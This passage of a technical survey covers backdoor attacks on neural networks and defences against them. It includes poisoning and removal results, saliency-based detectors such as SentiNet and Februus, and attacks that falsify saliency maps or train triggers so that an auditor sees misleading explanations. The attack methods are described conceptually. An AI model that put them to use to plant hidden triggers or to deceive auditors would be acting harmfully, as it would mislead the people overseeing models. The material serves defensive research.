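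Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that false labels alone cannot give an attacker this kind of protection. A backdoor planted through labels works only if the training program learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples of both kinds as the attacker used can run the same program and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule too complicated for the defender to learn. If the attacker's model misses at most 5% of triggered inputs and reacts to at most 1% of the others, the defender's copy will usually be just as accurate. In Kaneko's experiments on language models, the attack and the reconstruction either both succeeded or both failed.

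The proof covers dirty-label attacks such as BadNets, but not attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers or optimise the poisoned inputs. It also assumes the defender has labelled triggered examples, which are hard to get before an attack. After deployment, a quarantine like NNoculation's might collect some.

Another defence is to remove the backdoor without first detecting it. One TrojAI team did this with SEAM, which retrains a model on clean images with random labels until it has forgotten both its task and any backdoor, then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled images. Goldwasser and other colleagues later proved that removal without detection is possible for some problems, even when the backdoor is undetectable. Their method requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function. The defender runs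 the model on many random inputs instead of the suspicious one and calculates the answer from the outputs, so a trigger in the original input has no effect. Nobody knows of such a rule connecting the pixels of a photograph to the label "stop sign", so for image classifiers the evidence for removal without detection is still only experimental.

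## Saliency maps as a defence and as a target

A backdoor trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture in the classifier's decision, so a saliency map of a triggered image should highlight the trigger. A defender could then find it without knowing what it looks like or how the attacker planted it. Two defences, SentiNet and Februus, do this using Grad-CAM heat maps.

### SentiNet

A hot region is not suspicious by itself, because ordinary pictures have one too. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, therefore test whether the region can force its label onto other pictures:

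1. Classify the incoming picture. Suppose the label is "toaster".
2. Cut the picture into segments, classify each one, and note the most confident labels other than "toaster".
3. Make a Grad-CAM map for "toaster" and keep the area above 15% of the maximum heat. Do the same for the other labels and subtract their areas, so that a face or a banana next to the trigger drops out.
4. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean pictures and count how many the network now labels "toaster".
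5. Fill the region with random noise, paste it onto the same pictures, and record the network's average confidence.
6. Flag the incoming picture if both numbers are unusually high compared with those for clean pictures.

Step 5 is needed because a large region can change a label just by covering the object underneath. Suppose pasting a large picture of a dog onto the 100 pictures changes 60 of their labels to "dog". If noise of the same shape lowers the average confidence to 30%, the dog changed those labels mostly by covering the objects. A trigger might change 95 labels to "toaster", while noise in its place leaves the average confidence at 90%. The defender sets the boundary between normal and suspicious using only clean pictures, so they need no examples of an attack.

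Chou and colleagues tested the method on the face network trojaned by Liu, Ma and colleagues, on a traffic-sign network from *BadNets*, and on an untampered network attacked with adversarial patches.

| Network and pattern | Attacks detected | Clean pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, trojan square | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Traffic signs, flower sticker | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet, digital patch | 98.5% | 95.3% |
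| ImageNet, printed patch on video | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Chou and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.22%, but this average counts the face network twice, the digital patches twice and the traffic signs only once. They blame the weaker result for signs on that network's coarser heat maps, which included unrelated parts of the picture. Rejecting 13% of ordinary signs would be a serious problem for a car even when nobody is attacking it.

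Because SentiNet also catches patches on an untampered network, an alarm does not prove tampering.

### Februus

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the hot region from a suspicious picture instead of rejecting the picture, so the system can still return a label. It covers the region with a neutral colour, then uses a generative adversarial network to repaint it to match its surroundings. The classifier then labels the repainted picture. Leaving the region blank lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

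The repainting network learns from unlabelled pictures with randomly placed holes, so its training data are easy to collect. The defender uses clean, labelled test pictures to find the largest area that can be removed and repainted while lowering accuracy by less than 2%.

On four backdoored networks, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.25% or less. It treats every picture as suspicious, so it repaints clean ones too, but this lowered accuracy on them by only 0.07 to 1.65 percentage points. Februus took at most 30 milliseconds per picture. Doan and colleagues gave SentiNet's time for the same task as 23.3 seconds, although Chou and colleagues had estimated 2.5 seconds.

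Larger triggers leave Februus less of the image to use when repainting. When a sticker covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack succeeded 1.93% of the time after repainting, but the network classified only 80.61% of the repainted signs correctly. Februus also did worse against a face backdoor meant to work on only 50 of 170 people, which still succeeded 15.24% of the time, down from 97.95%. That backdoor depends on the face as well as the trigger, so the saliency map probably highlights both.

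### Triggers that the map misses

Both defences assume that the trigger occupies one or a few small areas and works on almost any picture. A blended pattern or a WaNet warp changes the whole picture, so there is no region to cut out. A trigger that works only on certain people should also evade SentiNet's pasting test, because it would have no effect on most of the 100 clean pictures. In December 2025, *CIS-BA* reported that Grad-CAM maps did not reveal its trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead.

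An attacker may also try to falsify the map. Chou and colleagues found that faint changes across a whole picture could produce almost any heat map they wanted. They excluded such changes from their threat model, in which the attacker controls only a patch. Noise confined to a patch could move the heat only to nearby areas, and lowering the patch's heat made the patch less effective at changing the label.

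Doan and colleagues tried training a backdoored network so that Grad-CAM would assign low saliency to the trigger. As they increased the weight on this goal, accuracy and attack success both fell, and the network's average confidence dropped below 20%. They concluded that hiding a trigger from Grad-CAM would expose the attacker, but later attacks showed that this was too optimistic.

### Two questions about an explanation attack

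An explanation attack changes an input or a model to make its explanations misleading. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on such attacks, the defences against them and related work. The main kinds of attack differ in whether the attacker alters the input, the model or both, and in whether the prediction changes, the explanation changes, or both do.

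Let $h(f, x)$ be the saliency map for model $f$ and picture $x$. An attacker who alters only the input looks for a similar picture $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \approx f(x) \quad \text{but} \quad h(f, x') \neq h(f, x)$$

Baniecki and Biecek credit the first such attack to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019). It resembles PGD, but each small step is chosen to change the saliency map as much as possible, rather than to change the label. The total change to the picture has to stay within a size limit, and the predicted class has to stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) went further and steered the map towards an image of the attacker's choice.

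*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their geometric explanation for why this works. In networks where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the class score is made up of flat pieces joined at edges. Crossing an edge hardly changes the score, but the gradient jumps to a new value. For example, a network can score a two-pixel picture by its larger pixel value, computed as $x_2 + \phi(x_1 - x_2)$. For pixel values of 0.51 and 0.50, the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map highlights only the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to 0.50 and 0.51, leaves the score at 0.51 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the map highlights only the second. A real network has so many of these edges that a picture is rarely far from one.

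These early attacks needed the network's gradients. *eXIAA* (2025) presents an input attack on explanations that needs no access to the model's weights.

An attacker who alters the model can affect every picture at once:

$$f'(x) \approx f(x) \quad \text{but} \quad h(f', x) \neq h(f, x) \quad \text{for ordinary pictures } x$$

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained networks so that two classes swapped saliency maps, or the maps no longer resembled the originals, while accuracy stayed high. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that such changes can hide a model's bias from an auditor. Viering and colleagues (2019) also changed a network's weights to falsify its Grad-CAM maps. In one version, the false map appeared only when the image contained a particular sticker.

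That version is an explanation-aware backdoor, because it needs an altered model and a trigger in the input. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) studied this kind of attack in much more detail. Fang and Choromanska call theirs the first backdoor against explanations to their knowledge, but the sticker used by Viering and colleagues seems to have come earlier. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that a single trigger can both change the prediction and control the explanation, which can defeat backdoor detectors that rely on explanations.

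| Attack | What the attacker alters | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | Input | Changes | Not controlled |
| BadNets | Model, then input | Changes with the trigger | Not controlled |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Input | Same class | Changes |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Input | Nearly the same | Changes to a chosen map |
| Heo and colleagues | Model | Mostly the same | Changes for ordinary pictures |
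| Viering and colleagues | Model, and in one version also the input | Mostly the same | Changes, in one version only with a sticker |
| Fang and Choromanska | Model, then input | Mostly the same | Changes with the trigger |
| Noppel and colleagues | Model, then input | Can change with the trigger | Controlled with the trigger |

### A trigger that moves the map and keeps the label

In Fang and Choromanska's attack, the attacker publishes a trained network for others to download. On ordinary pictures, the network gives correct labels and normal saliency maps. On a picture with the trigger, the label should still be correct, but the map highlights the wrong region.

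The attacker's training goal in *BadNets* covers only labels, not saliency maps. Fang and Choromanska keep the correct label on every triggered picture and add a second goal, which requires the saliency maps to match those of a network without a backdoor on clean pictures and to change on triggered ones.

This makes the poisoned pictures hard to find by checking labels, since none are false. But the attacker needs more power than in the face recognition attack of Chen and colleagues, because the goal for the maps is part of the training program, not the pictures. Someone who only contributes photographs could not carry out this version. The attack success rate cannot measure this backdoor, so Fang and Choromanska report a fooling success rate, the share of triggered pictures whose map has changed enough to pass a set threshold.

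They tested a targeted attack, which moves the heat to the border of the picture, where there is unlikely to be an object. They also tested a non-targeted attack, which moves heat from the pixels that mattered most in the original map to anywhere else.

The first task was to identify 200 species of bird, and the trigger was a common photo filter called "nashville". The second was to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays, and the trigger was a moiré pattern, the wavy lines that appear when somebody photographs a screen. Both triggers could appear without an attacker, for example when a doctor photographs an X-ray on a monitor.

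Fang and Choromanska attacked three explanation methods: Grad-CAM, the plain input gradient and VisualBackProp, which uses the network's activations and no gradients. The table lists the targeted attacks on one bird network and one X-ray network. The last two columns give the performance of the unattacked and attacked networks, measured by accuracy for birds and average AUC for X-rays.

| Task and explanation method | Clean maps preserved | Triggered maps moved | Clean pictures, honest / attacked | Triggered pictures, honest / attacked |
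|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 99.8% | 99.8% | 81.7% / 82.3% | 78.6% / 77.2% |
| Birds, input gradient | 90.7% | 43.5% | 81.7% / 77.7% | 78.6% / 75.9% |
| Birds, VisualBackProp | 98.5% | 99.9% | 81.7% / 81.4% | 78.6% / 78.1% |
| X-rays, Grad-CAM | 99.9% | 83.7% | 0.837 / 0.837 | 0.818 / 0.820 |
| X-rays, input gradient | 99.0% | 75.0% | 0.837 / 0.822 | 0.818 / 0.810 |
| X-rays, VisualBackProp | 100.0% | 94.0% | 0.837 / 0.836 | 0.818 / 0.825 |

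The photo filter makes birds slightly harder to recognise even for an unattacked network, and in these examples the attack reduces accuracy only a little further. The attack reduced accuracy more on a second bird network, VGG19, where accuracy on triggered pictures was 67.7% in the worst case, compared with 76.1% for the unattacked version.

The input gradient was the hardest method to fool on birds, but comparisons between methods are rough because Fang and Choromanska chose a separate success threshold for each combination of network, method and attack after examining the results. The difference between a success rate of 99.8% for one method and 75% for another may partly reflect their choice of thresholds.

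In one X-ray example, the attacked network's map of the clean image highlighted the abnormality that an expert had marked. Adding the moiré pattern left the diagnosis unchanged but moved the highlighted area elsewhere. A doctor who used the map to decide where to look could examine the wrong part of the lung. The experiments did not involve doctors, but Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which manipulated explanations deceived many of the 140 people who judged whether a program had correctly classified film reviews.

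The same training method also works in reverse. Fang and Choromanska trained networks to give a correct map only when the trigger was present, so that the trigger served as a key. On the bird network in the table, Grad-CAM gave a false map for 99.7% of pictures without the key and a correct map for every picture with it. They present this as a way to reserve explanations for selected users, but a company could also use it to keep correct maps from an outside auditor.

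### Why four standard defences failed

The photo filter and the moiré pattern do not change the class, so Neural Cleanse has no shortcut to find, and it flagged none of the attacked networks that Fang and Choromanska tested.

Fine-Pruning removes dormant neurons, but the fooling success rate stayed high until pruning had also damaged accuracy. In some non-targeted attacks, the success rate rose. The neurons that change the saliency map are probably ones the network also needs to recognise birds.

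Activation Clustering relies on poisoned pictures having features of another class, but a filtered picture of a sparrow labelled "sparrow" still has a sparrow's features. Fang and Choromanska compared 320 clean pictures with their triggered copies, and the method could hardly separate the two groups in most cases. It could separate them for some networks, so the attack does not always leave the activations unchanged.

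The fourth defence smooths each picture to remove fine patterns before classification. It did not help with birds, because smoothing does not undo the colour changes that a photo filter makes across the whole picture. Moiré lines are easier to remove, and on X-rays smoothing cut the success rate of the targeted attack from 83.7% to 17.5% for Grad-CAM and from 94.0% to 15.7% for VisualBackProp. On clean images, it lowered the AUC of the Grad-CAM network from 0.837 to 0.819. After smoothing, non-targeted attacks succeeded more often than targeted ones, at 73.7% for VisualBackProp. Fang and Choromanska write that none of the four defences works, which understates how well smoothing worked against targeted attacks on X-rays.

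### Defences for explanations

Most defences in Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey address altered inputs, and they found none that clearly addressed backdoors in explanations. One simple proposal was to average the maps from several methods, since an attacker who fools one may not fool the others. But Fang and Choromanska also trained networks to fool all three of the saliency methods they tested at once, so averaging those three would offer little protection.

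Other defences train a network so that its gradient changes gradually from one picture to the next. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims for guarantees about individual pixels. However, *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a map can be very stable and still highlight a misleading region. A user who downloads a finished model also has no control over how it was trained.

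Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, propose a repair for such users that needs no retraining. It concerns batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a filter's output $Z$:

$$Z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,\frac{Z - \hat{\mu}}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma} + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean $\hat{\mu}$ and variance $\hat{\sigma}$ are averages saved during training, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Kadir and colleagues compared attacked networks with clean ones and found that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ contributed to the backdoor. Their defence removes both and calculates the mean and variance from the images the network is currently processing.

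They tested it on backdoors of the kinds Noppel and colleagues introduced. In one CIFAR-10 network, the trigger was designed to change the Grad-CAM map but not the label. The repair reduced the mean squared difference between the triggered and honest maps from 0.33 to 0.05. Accuracy fell from 89% to 85% on triggered pictures and stayed at 91% on clean ones. For backdoors that also changed the label, the attack success rate with Grad-CAM fell from 100% to at most 1%.

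The repair was much less reliable when the attacker had targeted the plain input gradient. On German traffic signs, one backdoor still worked 57% of the time, and in another network, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 80% to 10%. The method works best on batches of more than five pictures, so the explanation of one picture depends partly on the others in its batch. It also has nothing to replace in a network without batch normalisation. Kadir and colleagues easily planted the same backdoors in such networks and left a defence for those networks to future work.

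### Checks that do not rely on the map

A saliency map that highlights a sticker on a stop sign is useful evidence of a trigger, especially if adding the sticker to other pictures makes the classifier give them the same label. A normal-looking map is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who controlled the training may have trained the classifier to produce it. Defenders therefore need at least one check that doesn't depend on the map.

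If the trigger changes the label, trigger inversion, STRIP or NNoculation may still catch it, because none of them uses a saliency map.

If the label stays correct, those methods have no wrong prediction to find. A hash or signature can still show whether somebody replaced the publisher's file. The user can also test the map by covering parts of the picture. If the map attributes the label "sparrow" to the border of a bird picture, covering the border should lower the score for "sparrow" more than covering the bird does. If the opposite happens, the map is wrong, whatever the cause.

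This test can mislead because a picture with a blank area differs from anything in the training set. The network may change its output because the picture looks strange, not because the covered part mattered. SentiNet's noise test is meant to correct for a similar problem. Researchers who compare explanation methods have long faced this difficulty too, and they can use backdoors to avoid it.

### Planted triggers as known answers

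For an ordinary prediction, nobody knows exactly which pixels the network used, so there is no correct map to compare a saliency map with. With a planted trigger, we know much more about what the map should show. If a network labels a picture "cat" only when a watermark is present, a good saliency map for "cat" should highlight the watermark.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, built a test called BackX on this idea. They plant a backdoor, show the network a triggered picture $\tilde{x}$, and ask an explanation method for the most important pixels. They then restore those pixels from the clean original $x$:

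$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} \odot (1 - S) + x \odot S$$

The mask $S$ is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. If the method has found the trigger, the restored picture $\hat{x}$ no longer contains it, and the classifier should again give the correct label. A low attack success rate after restoration is therefore a good result for the explanation method. The restored pixels come from a real photograph, so the picture stays much closer to the training data than it would if those pixels were left blank.

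A second measure, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method selects. If a trigger covers 100 pixels and the 100 highest-ranked pixels include 80 of them, the recall is 80%. A third measure is whether the score for the attacker's class falls and the score for the correct class recovers, which guards against methods that only disrupt the network's output.

Yang and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and the input gradient, with visible and invisible triggers. They criticised an earlier benchmark that also used planted triggers, because it could not guarantee that the trigger alone had changed the prediction. Their watermark overlaps different parts of different training images, so the network learns to respond to the watermark and not to the image beneath it.

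The tester knows where the trigger is, but not which of its pixels the network uses. Neural Cleanse showed that part of a trigger can be enough to set off the backdoor. A faithful map of such a network might leave out the rest of the trigger and score lower on recall, even though it is correct. In that case, restoring the original pixels is a fairer test, because the label recovers as soon as the part the network uses is gone.
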